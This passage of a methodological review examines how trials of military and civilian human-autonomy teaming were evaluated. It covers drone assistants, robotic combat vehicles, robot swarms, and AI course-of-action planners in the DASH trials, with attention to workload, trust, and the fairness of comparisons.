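The median number of messages hardly changed, at 14 in the first scenario and 15 in the other two. The median number of tasks handed over rose from 14 in the first scenario to 20.5 in the third. The increase from low to medium automation was significant, but the difference between medium and high was not. Practice could explain some of the rise, but practised users would probably have sent more messages too. More likely, people handed over more tasks because each message could include more of them. They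 still averaged only about 1.4 tasks per message in the third scenario, though they could have requested three refills at once.

NASA-TLX workload ratings did not differ significantly between scenarios, which is mildly surprising because practice and a more capable agent should both have made the third scenario easier. Brown and colleagues suggest that scenario difficulty and interface design affect workload more than small improvements in automation do. They also found that success depended mainly on who worked out the best way to fight the fire, which would have hidden any benefit of working well with the agent.

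### The second fire

About three minutes into each scenario, a second fire broke out and the agent reported it in the chat box. The box made no sound and did not flash, and only four of the first ten participants noticed.

Brown and colleagues also asked participants to rate their workload from 1 to 100 every minute. Among the first ten participants, these ratings fell significantly from one scenario to another. The drop was not clearly a benefit of automation, because several of the people whose workload fell had put out the first fire and thought they were finished while the second was still burning.

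For the other ten participants, the agent sent additional messages, and an experimenter told anyone who hadn't noticed the second fire by the fifth minute to check the chat. The apparent benefit then disappeared. Median workload was 60 with low automation, 67.5 with medium and 50 with high, and the differences were not significant. A developer who saw only the first ten participants' ratings might have concluded that the agent was reducing their workload.

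The change also coincided with a reversal in preferences. When asked in which scenario they had worked best with the automation, all of the first ten chose high automation, but only one of the second ten did, and most of the rest chose medium. Brown and colleagues do not explain the reversal. The agent's additional messages may have contributed, and everyone in the second group knew about both fires, so they were judging the agent in a harder situation. The groups were also made up of different people, though a reversal this complete is very unlikely to be due to chance.

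### The person behind the agent

The agent was a member of the research team typing in another room, so this was another Wizard of Oz study. The hidden person, or wizard, usually follows a script, which researchers can change between runs to vary what the supposed software can do. Brown and colleagues told participants by email afterwards that the agent had been a person. They did not ask in any questionnaire whether participants had believed it was software, and some may have guessed that it wasn't.

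An earlier experiment at the same school showed that the belief matters. In *Automated Intelligent Agents*, Colebank (2008) put 36 officers into teams of three to play C3Fire. A research associate joined each team as a fourth player and ran the fuel trucks. He played one game openly in the room and the other secretly from elsewhere, while the team believed that software was running the trucks. He followed the same script in both games, and half the teams played the "software" game first.

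The officers rated their confidence in the fuel-truck operator at 4.17 out of 5 on average when they knew he was human and 3.19 when they thought he was software. Across all the teams, they gave orders to his trucks themselves 12 times in the first case and 103 times in the second. Team performance did not differ significantly. The belief that he was software probably caused much of this distrust, but perhaps not all of it, because he sent his teammates a few chat messages when they knew he was human and none when they thought he was software.

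A Wizard of Oz study can therefore show how people treat something they believe to be a machine, but it is much worse at showing how they would treat the real machine. Brown and colleagues used a person partly because a person would understand participants better than a simple program could. If an officer typed "top up the ones in the north", a person would look at the map and send water to the right trucks. A program might reject the message or refill the wrong trucks, and the officer would have to spend time rephrasing it. Brown and colleagues' workload figures leave out most of that effort.

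Having a hidden person stand in for the software can also make a poor idea look good. IMPACT's operators rarely called plays through its unreliable speech system. If a hidden person had been listening instead, the operators might have used speech far more, and the team might have concluded that they wanted to give orders by voice.

Wizards make mistakes, such as overlooking a message when several arrive at once, and they may improve or tire over 20 sessions. Laurel Riek reviewed 54 Wizard of Oz experiments with robots from 2001 to 2011 and found that only about 4% reported measuring the wizard's errors and 5% reported training the wizard beforehand. Most (91%) restricted what the wizard could say or do, but only 11% restricted what the wizard could understand. Restricting what the wizard can understand would make the wizard more like software, for example by having the wizard reply "not recognised"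 to any request outside a fixed list of commands.

### NASA's assistant for drone pilots

In the last of these experiments, *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2024), Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues had ten certified drone pilots supervise four simulated drones mapping a wildfire, using working station software and a scripted assistant. Participants seemed to prefer a system that did not improve their scores. Military evaluators are likely to meet the same problem, although this was a civilian study and none of the pilots reported any military flight time.

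The control station, a heavily modified version of one from AFRL, had a map, a timeline and three plays: return to base, land immediately, or give one drone's remaining route to another. In the unassisted mode, pilots had to notice problems themselves and choose a play. In the assisted mode, the station also displayed a risk score from 0 to 100 and a graph of its history, and an assistant reported changes in a chat window. When the score reached 50, the assistant recommended a play and selected it in the menu. Pilots could type "why" to get the reasons. They still made every decision, so the assistant had about as much authority as the agent in Rebensky and colleagues' consent condition.

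Each pilot flew four trials of about 15 minutes, two with the assistant and two without, and the team varied which mode came first. In one trial of each pair, a single drone's battery started draining too fast. In the other, the weather changed and visibility dropped for all four drones.

| Average rating | With assistant | Without assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 20.9 | 22.4 |
| Situation awareness (SART, maximum 46) | 27.3 | 27.4 |
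| Trust (1 to 5) | 4.55 | 4.33 |

None of these differences was significant, and Dulchinos and colleagues reported no significant difference in objective performance either. But nine of the ten pilots strongly agreed that the assistant was useful for the mission, and the tenth somewhat agreed. All ten said the assisted station had the right capabilities for the problems they faced. Only four said the same of the unassisted station, while four wanted more capabilities and two thought it had more than necessary. The pilots also agreed more strongly that the assisted station gave them enough situation awareness to handle unplanned events (4.7 against 4.0 out of 5, p = 0.045). The researchers did not ask the pilots to choose between the two modes, so they inferred the preference from these answers.

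With only ten pilots, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The small sample is a reasonable explanation for the lack of a clear difference in workload and trust, where the averages leaned toward the assistant. It is less convincing for situation awareness, where the averages were almost identical. The scales also had little room to show an improvement, because workload was already very low without the assistant and trust was already high. Even the weather problem, which was meant to be harder, barely raised workload.

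The assistant came with a chat window, a coloured risk score and a menu that filled in automatically. Pilots may have liked these features, or liked having the newer version, without getting much help from the recommendations. Eight pilots liked having the assistant's messages in a separate chat window from those of other people on the mission. However, both modes had the same map, timeline and plays, so fewer other differences could have affected the comparison than in the IMPACT experiment.

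**A benefit outside the main tests.** The researchers also recorded which pilots responded to each problem by calling a play:

| Problem | With assistant | Without assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Draining battery | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Poor visibility | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

These differences are large, but the paper gives no significance test. If the assistant had made no difference in the battery problem, a split this lopsided among the same ten people would occur less than 1% of the time. Comparing response times understates the benefit because it leaves out people who never responded. In the weather trials, the ten pilots who responded with the assistant took an average of 33.5 seconds to call a play, and the five who responded without it took 66.8.

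This explains the preference better than the other two accounts. Several pilots gave it as their reason, including one who wrote that the assistant's reminder "made sure I didn't miss anything". It also helps explain why the workload and awareness ratings did not change. A pilot who hasn't noticed a failing battery has no extra work and no reason to feel unaware, just as Brown and colleagues' participants relaxed while the second fire burned. A SAGAT question about which drone would run out of power first might well have shown a difference that SART could not.

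The trials don't establish how large the benefit would be in real operations, because the team scripted the assistant's messages to give timely and correct warnings. Real software might not detect the problems reliably, and pilots might stop paying attention after a week of false alarms. A simple battery alarm that recommended nothing might also have achieved much of the same effect. In that case, the benefit would have come from automated monitoring, and the study would provide little evidence about letting software help with decisions.

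The pilots' opinions of the unassisted station are another reason to look at what people did. Seven of the ten said it gave them all the information they needed, but only two had responded to the draining battery in that mode, so at least five of those seven had not. The battery readings were on the timeline, but nothing had prompted the pilots to look at them.

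## Field trials: what operators did when they could choose

In three field studies with real vehicles, operators decided from moment to moment how much to leave to the machines, and researchers recorded both what the operators did and what they thought. The pilots in the NASA study could ignore their assistant but could not change how much authority it had.

### Armed robots at Fort Carson

In the summer of 2020, soldiers from the US Army's 4th Infantry Division tested four robotic combat vehicles at Fort Carson, Colorado. The robots were M113 troop carriers with remote controls and machine guns, and the soldiers operated them from inside two modified Bradley fighting vehicles. Lacdan (2020) reported in *Robotic combat vehicles display next-gen features in live-fire exercises* that the soldiers could control the robots from up to two kilometres away, though they struggled to reach that distance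 in dense forest.

Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, studied the twelve soldiers who took part at Fort Carson. Each Bradley held six of them. Two ran the Bradley, and the other four worked in pairs, each pair controlling one robot. An operator drove the robot and a gunner fired its weapon. The Army hopes one person might eventually control several robots, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025), but each robot there needed two people.

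The four robot crews went through a live-fire course, where evaluators scored them on how quickly they dealt with their targets. A score of at least 70 out of 100 qualifies:

| Engagement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew 3 | 100 | 89 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 689 |
| Crew 4 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 600 |
| Crew 6 | 100 | 85 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 685 |
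| Crew 7 | 0 | 5 | 94 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 299 |

The crews qualified in 23 of the 28 engagements. Crew 7, the least experienced, had four of the five failures and was slow to spot targets and to fire. The crews were scored against the Army's standard for crews who ride in their own vehicles, and there was no low-autonomy condition. Six of the seven engagements were defensive, which normally means firing from a stationary vehicle. The scores are therefore good evidence that soldiers can shoot accurately by remote control, but they provide very little evidence about autonomous driving.

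The soldiers' opinions of the robots were much less favourable. Robot crews rated them on scales from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral:

| Average rating | Operators | Gunners |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 2.14 | 3.50 |
| Safe | 1.86 | 3.67 |
| Trustworthy | 1.57 | 3.50 |
| Autonomous capability | 1.43 | 2.00 |

If the soldiers answered in whole points, the operators' averages and standard deviations are consistent with seven answers, six of which gave autonomous capability the lowest possible mark, and the gunners' figures are consistent with six answers. That makes thirteen answers from eight soldiers, so some apparently answered more than once.

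Operators also had little trust in the cameras and displays meant to show them their surroundings, rating them 26 out of 100 on average, while the other three crew positions averaged between 43 and 52. The Army's top enlisted soldier, who had sat at the controls during a demonstration, was more enthusiastic. In Army Times' *Army's 4th ID runs robot wingmen on scouting maneuvers* (2020), he called the technology "clearly a game changer", though he was talking about what it might do in ten years rather than the performance the crews had just rated.

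### Why the crews worked by hand

Brewer and colleagues found that soldiers did many tasks manually and were slow to adopt the new technology. Distrust could explain this and fits the low ratings, but technical faults could have caused both the ratings and the manual driving. Gunners also rated autonomous driving poorly without having used it, and the researchers suspect that the operators had influenced them.

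Poor training is a less convincing explanation. The soldiers practised in simulation and then on the vehicles, and the general in charge said they learned the controls in days rather than the weeks he had expected, according to *Fort Carson Soldiers Complete Phase I of Next Generation Combat Vehicle Testing* (2020), a caption from DVIDS, the US military's media service. However, soldiers can learn the controls in days and still not know which slopes the autonomous mode can handle.

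Habit probably contributed, since soldiers have normally driven and aimed by hand throughout their careers. If habit were the main cause, crews would keep driving by hand after engineers fixed the faults. The Fort Carson trial can't test this because the crews only had the early version.

The crews also had good reasons to avoid the automation. The robots had a speed limit in autonomous mode for safety, their sensors could not tell a shallow puddle from a deep hole, and the displays had technical problems. Manual control had drawbacks too. One sergeant complained that he couldn't see down steep slopes, and another found the pace of working with the all-round cameras challenging. Even so, a crew that wanted to get somewhere quickly without losing its robot would often have been right to drive it manually.

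The best explanation for most of the manual driving therefore seems to be that the crews rightly judged the automation to be immature. But nobody measured how the autonomous mode would have performed on the same ground, so the crews may also have driven by hand in places where it would have worked.

The Army decided in 2025 not to sign a contract for the vehicle and asked industry for cheaper options (Breaking Defense, 2025). It has continued to pursue autonomous driving separately. The U.S. Army's *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy* announced a May 2026 evaluation of commercial systems, partly to assess their reliability.

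### A robot team with and without its operator

*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) compared human-robot teams with fully autonomous robots, a comparison missing at Fort Carson, though it did so in a civilian setting. The study adapted the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest in which robots search tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces for objects such as backpacks, drills and mannequins representing survivors. The robots came from Team CSIRO Data61, which tied for the top score in the 2021 final but lost the tie-break.

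The comparison uses 12 of the study's 16 missions, because the other four were earlier cave runs with no autonomous condition. Each of the 12 lasted half an hour, on an outdoor course in Brisbane with 16 hidden objects. Two men, who had each done about 100 earlier runs, supervised three or four ground robots. In six missions, the operator could direct the robots however he liked. In the other six, he started them and then had to leave them alone.

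Even then he checked their finds, because the detection software raised many false alarms. He was therefore involved in both conditions but could give orders in only one.

| | Operator could direct robots | Operator could only confirm finds |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Safety-related events | 2 | 3 |
| Average wait before the operator looked at a find | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
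| Average time from looking to submitting it | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |

The operators' help raised the share of objects found from 84% to 94%, but not all of the gain came from directing the robots. Operators could correct a wrong label or location only in the missions where they were in charge, and one said that such a correction had earned a point. In one autonomous mission, two finds also came too late to count.

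The benefit of the operator's help varied a lot between courses. On one, an extra obstacle narrowed a passage, and the robots got stuck on their own but got through with the operator's help. On another, the robots found all 16 objects four minutes sooner by themselves than with the operator's help. Two of the six pairs of missions tied on objects found. If the operator-led team won the other four, a sweep by either team would happen by chance about one time in eight.

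The operator-led mission came first on every course. This gave the robots no obvious advantage in the second mission, since the operator couldn't pass on what he had learned. In the second mission he only had to check finds, but he had also already seen the objects, so it is hard to say how much of the slower checking in the first mission was due to directing robots.

When operators were free to choose, they drove a robot by hand for about two minutes per mission. For 70% of mission time they used "directed autonomy", in which the operator assigns tasks or marks priority areas and the robots work out the rest. The robots ran without any direction for 12% of the time.

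Yet the operators often described their involvement as minimal. One said after a mission, "I don't think I needed probably any involvement to be honest". After the first mission, the same operator doubted that his hints had been necessary. With those hints, however, the team had found 15 objects eleven and a half minutes sooner than the robots later did alone. Operators may have underestimated the effect of marking a priority area because it takes only seconds but can influence the robots' search for much longer.

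The operators' workload ratings matched the logs more closely. On NASA-TLX, both operators rated mental demand, time pressure and effort significantly higher when they could direct the robots. They rated their own performance about the same in both conditions, although the team found more objects when the operators helped.

Watching the robots work alone also led the operators to report more trust in them and to say they would intervene less in future. One concluded he should "just leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason why you should intervene". That advice would have worked on the course where the robots did better alone, but not at the blocked passage unless he recognised the blockage as a clear-cut reason. Such intentions may not predict behaviour very well, since one operator said he had wanted to step in more often that day, either because the course was harder or because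 he was in a bad mood.

### One commander and about 100 robots

DARPA's OFFSET programme (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) tested much larger groups of robots at military training sites built to look like towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* Their evidence comes from the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, where two people who had helped develop the system took turns commanding the swarm.

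The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the vehicles moving through a tabletop model of the town. The commander gave orders called tactics, which were much like plays. One tactic was to survey a building, and the commander could either choose the drones for it or let the software choose them. The first waves launched according to a plan written beforehand.

The figure of 100 needs qualification. On the day distinguished visitors came to watch, the team set out 91 real vehicles, and the commander deployed 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. Simulated vehicles brought the total to 103. Other people changed batteries, watched for accidents and told the commander what was needed next. The other OFFSET team divided its people into five roles. Its commander planned the mission but did not directly command the swarm, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023).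 So whether one person "commands" a swarm depends partly on which jobs count as command.

**Workload from body sensors.** Adams and colleagues split workload into five components: cognitive, physical, auditory, speech and visual. A chest strap recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded noise. The software took 30 seconds of data at a time and calculated the average of each signal, how much it varied and whether it was rising or falling. A separate neural network turned these figures into an estimate for each component it could measure. The software then combined the components every five seconds:

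workload = 100 × (measured components + substitutes for missing ones) ÷ 70.4.

The divisor, 70.4, is the highest total in an earlier model of the work, so the result runs from 0 to 100. A result of 60 or more counts as overload, and 25 or less counts as underload. If the measured components came to 32 and the substitutes to 8, the result would be 100 × 40 ÷ 70.4, or about 57, just below the overload threshold.

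An eye tracker would not fit with the headset, so visual workload was always a fixed value from a model of one person supervising one aircraft. The method therefore could not detect when a commander had too much to look at, although one commander considered visual workload the largest part of the job. The noise meter also kept failing, so the team filled the gaps with random values from the range of its good readings.

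About 3% of the 12,181 usable estimates were in the overload range, and none were in the underload range. But while the visitors were watching, 16% of estimates showed overload, compared with under 5% for the rest of that shift.

The total also includes time when few vehicles were moving. The next day, network failures kept almost all the real vehicles on the ground for the first hour and a half. The longest overload of the exercise, just over four minutes, came then, while the commander was trying to get orders through the faulty system. With faults like these, a swarm of 30 might well be harder to command than a reliable swarm of 100.

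The commanders also rated their own workload about every ten minutes. These ratings averaged 33 on a 100-point scale, against 47 for the sensor estimates, but the gap means little because the two scales have different starting points. Correlation is a better test of whether the measures agree. For the three shifts where Adams and colleagues list both measures at the same moments, the correlations work out at about −0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation. The −0.6 comes from the visitors' day, when the commander tended to report less workload as the sensors indicated more.

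Neither measure is clearly the right one. Stress raises the heart rate, which could inflate the sensor readings. At the start of that shift, the sensors put physical workload above 60 for someone standing in a room with two hand controllers. Self-ratings can depend on what came just before. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) had 34 people watch seven-second clips of simulated drones, name the colour of one that vanished and rate their workload. When the swarm changed by two drones between clips, accuracy hardly changed, but people tended to report more workload at a given swarm size if the swarm had just shrunk to that size than if it had stayed the same. When the swarm changed by eight drones, accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases, but the pattern in the ratings disappeared.

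One success is enough to show that something is possible, so the exercise is evidence that a highly trained developer with a support team can do the task. It can't show how many ordinary officers could do the same or how much training time they would need. The 12,181 estimates don't help with this, because they come from two commanders and consecutive estimates share most of their data. The difference between the commanders is also hard to interpret, because the one with the higher average workload (50 against 44) also had the visitors and the worst of the wind and network trouble.

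Both commanders said that choosing vehicles by hand added to their workload, and one felt "red lined" when doing it continuously. But this commander could not trust the software to choose, because it would assign real and simulated vehicles alike. At one point the order was to launch only simulated drones, and a mistake could have launched a real one near the safety crew.

### Stated and shown preferences

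The field trials suggest that what operators do with a system may not show what they want from it. IMPACT's operators praised speech commands but rarely used them to call plays, which does not necessarily mean the praise was insincere. The OFFSET commander chose vehicles by hand while wanting the software to do it, and someone reading only a log of that shift would wrongly conclude that the commander preferred manual control.

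Operators can only choose among the options that work at the time. Suppose a crew like those at Fort Carson drives 40 stretches of road and uses the autonomous mode on 12 of them, or 30%. If the mode was working properly on only 15 stretches, including those 12, the crew used it on 80% of the stretches where it worked. A buyer might drop the autonomous mode on the basis of the first figure but have it repaired on the basis of the second. The U.S. Army's *1-7 Cav support Army senior leaders with robotic vehicles' decision-making* reports that the manager of the Army's follow-up experiment called soldier feedback "the foundation" for decisions about which vehicles to acquire.

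A trial can record both kinds of preference without much extra equipment. The software should log every switch between manual and automatic control, along with whether the automation was working and whether someone had ordered the switch. Soon afterwards, an evaluator can replay the moment, as the AIM team did, and ask the operator why they switched. The trial should also include some runs in which operators must use the automation and some in which they can't. In Robinson and colleagues' missions, for example, only comparison with the autonomous runs showed that the operator's hints had saved eleven minutes.

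The questionnaire should ask which mode operators would use tomorrow on the current system and, separately, which they would want if everything worked as designed. A Fort Carson driver could answer "manual" to the first and "autonomous" to the second without contradiction.

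## AI that recommends courses of action to command staff

Software that advises a command staff produces courses of action (COAs), which are plans setting out who will do what, with which forces and when. The staff compares several COAs and recommends one to the commander. Most of the plans are never carried out, so nobody finds out whether they would have worked. Robots and drones are easier to evaluate in this respect, because evaluators can check whether a vehicle reached its destination.

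A problem can also have several good solutions. Suppose a missile launcher threatens a convoy. One plan sends a bomber at once with little escort, another waits forty minutes for jamming aircraft, and a third reroutes the convoy. Two experienced officers might choose differently because one worries more about the aircrew and the other about the schedule. Because there is no single correct answer, experts have to judge the quality of each plan, and their judgments depend partly on who they are and what they look for.

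### How well experts agree

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) measured this agreement while testing twenty language models on mission analysis, the step in which a staff reads the available documents and defines the problem before anyone proposes a course of action. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and 1,257 pass/fail items for grading the models' briefs. To pass one item, a brief must identify the tension between protecting civilians now and preparing for a regime change that nobody has approved. Other items describe errors, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

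Each thing a brief should contain carries a weight of 9, 5 or 2, and each wrong move costs 5 or 9:

score = (weights of requirements met − penalties) ÷ total weight of all requirements.

Suppose a rubric has three requirements, weighted 9, 5 and 2, with the first being critical. A brief that meets the first and third but loses 5 points for a mistake scores (11 − 5) ÷ 16, or 0.38. A brief that misses the critical requirement but meets the other two without mistakes scores 7 ÷ 16, or 0.44. A commander might well prefer the first brief despite its lower score, so even a detailed rubric depends on someone's judgement about what matters.

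Four qualified planners independently applied 19 items to each of ten briefs and split two against two on 26 of the 190 verdicts. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If each planner fails about two-thirds of the items, a kappa of 0.42 means that two planners agree about 74% of the time, compared with 55% by chance. Experts have more room to disagree when they judge whether a whole plan is "viable" than when they answer narrow yes-or-no questions, as these planners did.

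A quick expert review could miss some of the models' mistakes, because a reviewer looking for errors in a fluent plan may not notice a risk that the plan never mentions. About 60% of the failed requirements were outright omissions, and under 2% involved incorrect or unsupported statements. The models met 58% of the requirements that a single document answered directly, but only 33% of those that they had to infer.

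The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Nobody knows whether a human staff would do better, because the planners graded briefs but didn't write any.

### The DASH trials

The US Air Force has compared AI with human planners in two-week trials called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, which it has held in Las Vegas since April 2025. Developers write AI tools for one part of the job of battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. Serving battle managers then try the tools in a simulation.

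The main figures for 2025 come from three official announcements. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, covers the first trial, the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) the second, and Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the third:

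| | DASH 1 (April 2025) | DASH 2 (July 2025) | DASH 3 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Identify possible actions toward a target or other entity | Match weapons to targets | Build complete COAs |
| Battle managers | US and Canadian | US | US, Canadian and British |
| Development teams | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Speed | Human-machine teams decided seven times faster | Software took under 10 seconds | Software took under 1 minute, people about 19 |
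| Quantity | Three times as many valid solutions | 30 times as many options | No figure |
| Quality | Software errors on par with human errors | Software accuracy on par with people | Best tool 97% viable, people 48% |

In the first trial, all the battle managers worked through a scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new AI software, so they had had some practice by the time they used the AI. Practice is unlikely to make anyone seven times faster, but it may account for part of the gain. None of the three announcements includes the number of battle managers who took part or the number of plans the graders judged.

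Officials have given inconsistent figures for the second trial. Major General Robert Claude said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software took about 8 seconds and people took 16 minutes, which makes the software 120 times faster. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, put the speedup at sixteen times in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Claude also said that the software produced ten COAs to the humans' three, but according to the official announcement, it produced 30 times as many. The officials may have been counting different things, but neither explained his method. The announcement's figures, "under 10 seconds" and "30 times", are safer to quote.

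Having many options may not help the staff much. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. With three minutes per problem, a battle manager would have to read an option every 0.6 seconds to get through them all. In practice, people see the options the software ranks highest, so graders should concentrate on the first few.

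Some of the errors also shared a cause. According to the announcement, changing one algorithm would have raised the validity of one tool's recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. That one fault therefore caused about two-thirds of the tool's bad recommendations, and it could invalidate hundreds of options at once.

Claude's example of a bad recommendation was an infrared-guided weapon for a target under cloud. The plan looks sensible until someone checks the weather, and a battle manager might take longer to notice the problem than the software took to write the plan. The 8 seconds therefore exclude checking, which is part of the time that matters to a commander.

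### 97% against 48%

The third trial produced the most striking result, but it compared the best of seven tools with typical human performance. Henley gives no score for the other six. Choosing the highest score raises the result even if the tools are equally good. If each tool had a true success rate of 85% and graders judged 30 of its plans, the top score would average about 93%. This effect could explain a few points of the 49-point gap, but far from all of it.

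The trial's conditions probably explain more. Ohlund discussed them in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers chose problems outside the battle managers' normal training, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship, and put the participants under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The trial also used unclassified approximations of the classified networks and data that participants normally work with.

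People and software received the same briefing, about 20 pages that included tables of missile and jammer performance. The people often forgot or misremembered it under pressure, whereas "the computer does not forget," Ohlund said. But the company behind the 97% tool had also cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. Giving the battle managers a similarly well-organised reference sheet would have made the comparison fairer, and that improvement would have been easy to test separately.

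The 48% therefore describes people working on unfamiliar problems with unfamiliar data, and does not show that experienced staffs get half their ordinary plans wrong. The software's result is still impressive because it had to handle an unusual crisis quickly, as a real staff sometimes must. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps toward an executable plan.

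The trial also could not fully test for the kind of mistake Claude had described, because the simulation did not model weather properly and organisers announced effects such as airfield closures themselves. A tool could score 97% in the trial and still recommend sending infrared weapons into cloud.

None of the announcements states who graded the plans, what made a plan "viable and tactically valid", or whether graders knew which plans came from software. If the same people graded every plan, ordinary disagreement between them is unlikely to produce a 49-point gap. But knowing the source could bias them in either direction, and a machine's neatly formatted plan may look more complete than one an officer typed in a hurry.

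There is also no viability figure for plans that people and software produced together, which is how the Air Force intends to use the tools. One battle manager, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the AI's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. A staff needs to know how often officers turn such a draft into a sound plan, and how often they spoil one that was already sound. To find out, graders would have to judge plans from people, software and the two together without knowing which produced each plan.

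### What operators thought, and the 2026 rounds

The Air Force has published no operator ratings from these trials. Henley described the evidence from the first trial as "anecdotal". Researchers from AFRL's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on workload and teamwork in the second, but the U.S. Department of War announcement includes no scores. The only evidence from the third is quotations. Nguyen said she was sceptical at first and came to trust the tools more, but a public affairs office chose that quotation, and one officer's experience can't show how common such changes were.

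In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three tasks in a larger event called MASH. One tool proposed possible actions, a second matched weapons to them, and a third built complete COAs. Different companies supplied the tools for each run. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley describes Air Force and Space Force personnel working as "expert evaluators" with developers sitting directly behind them.

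Linking tools in this way can compound errors. If each of the three gives a sound answer 90% of the time and none corrects another's mistakes, all three will be right only 73% of the time. Someone who rates the final plan as poor may not know which tool caused the problem, especially since all of them shared one interface.

Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said that a task had taken his team up to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they could finish five or six. His estimate is encouraging, but the AI's effect can't be separated from the effects of the team's week of practice and the changes developers made to the software throughout. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was still under way and that early trends resembled the previous results (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*).

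Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* describes another DASH trial, held in July 2026. A Space Force officer led a mixed crew through baseline runs and runs with companies' tools. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the crew and developers could see measurements from each trial as it happened, but gives no results. In the same article, Ohlund said future trials would include ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer". The share of viable plans will be even less informative for those problems, because several plans may be viable and the staff will have to choose between their risks.

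*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a comparison at the US Army's staff college in which a traditional staff of 14 students and a team of two students with AI agents carried out the same planning step. This design suits a commander who wants to know whether a much smaller staff could cope. But the teams differed in both size and software, so a third team of two students without the agents would help to show what the agents contributed.

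### An adviser that estimates its own reliability

An AI adviser might be easier to supervise if it could warn people when its advice was likely to be wrong. Canadian researchers developed one, Cognitive Shadow, that learns from people's decisions and estimates its own reliability in different situations. *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment* (Schulze, Gallant and colleagues, 2026) reports the baseline phase of a future test of the system. Participants in this phase had no AI help, so there are no results yet on how the system's advice or confidence estimates affect decisions or ratings.

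The analysis covers 35 people recruited at Université Laval, 89% of them students. In each 12-minute scenario, they watched a map with 30 ships or other contacts and classified each as friendly, uncertain or suspect. They did this by counting warning signs, such as a ship switching off its identification signal. Up to two meant friendly, three or four meant uncertain, and five or more meant suspect. The signs changed during the scenario, so participants had to keep checking. After a training run, everyone did three scenarios in varying orders.

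The participants classified 81% of contacts correctly on average. When they made mistakes, they tended to choose the less threatening label, and they correctly identified only 60% to 75% of the suspect ships, depending on the scenario. Cognitive Shadow will learn to imitate people from these data and could also learn their consistent mistakes, so the later phases should check whether it underestimates threats too.

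Participants rated their confidence at 74 out of 100. Their workload averaged 258 out of 500 on a shortened NASA-TLX that summed five scales. After each scenario, the researchers tested situation awareness with true-or-false statements. Participants got 57% to 67% right, where guessing would give 50%, and were somewhat overconfident in their answers.

Schulze and colleagues intended their three scenarios to be equally demanding, and ratings of workload and confidence did not differ significantly between them. But accuracy was 77% in the blockade scenario and 85% in the search-and-rescue one. If a later experiment provided AI only in the search-and-rescue scenario and compared the results with the blockade scenario, the AI could appear to raise accuracy by eight points even if it had no effect. Rotating the scenarios between the conditions with and without AI would prevent this.

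Every ship in this task has a correct label, so if the adviser's estimated reliability in some situation is 80%, researchers will be able to check that by counting how often it is right there. Estimates from a COA tool are much harder to check. Its developers could try to predict how often experts would approve a plan, but when experts agree only moderately, the accuracy of an 80% estimate will depend on which experts they ask.

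### Whether test results carry over to the field

In June 2026 the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, launched Agent Network. Its AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, argue that current methods may not be enough to fulfil such promises, because good test results may be weak evidence about the system that a unit later uses.

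Richard and colleagues describe what a tester needs as a claim, evidence and an argument connecting the two. The claim might be that a planning agent respects no-fly zones, and the evidence might be 500 test runs without a violation. The argument is that the agent will work in the field much as it did in those runs. The researchers extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO ones, and found eight assumptions behind the practices. They conclude that agents weaken all eight assumptions, which damages the argument even though the evidence itself may be sound.

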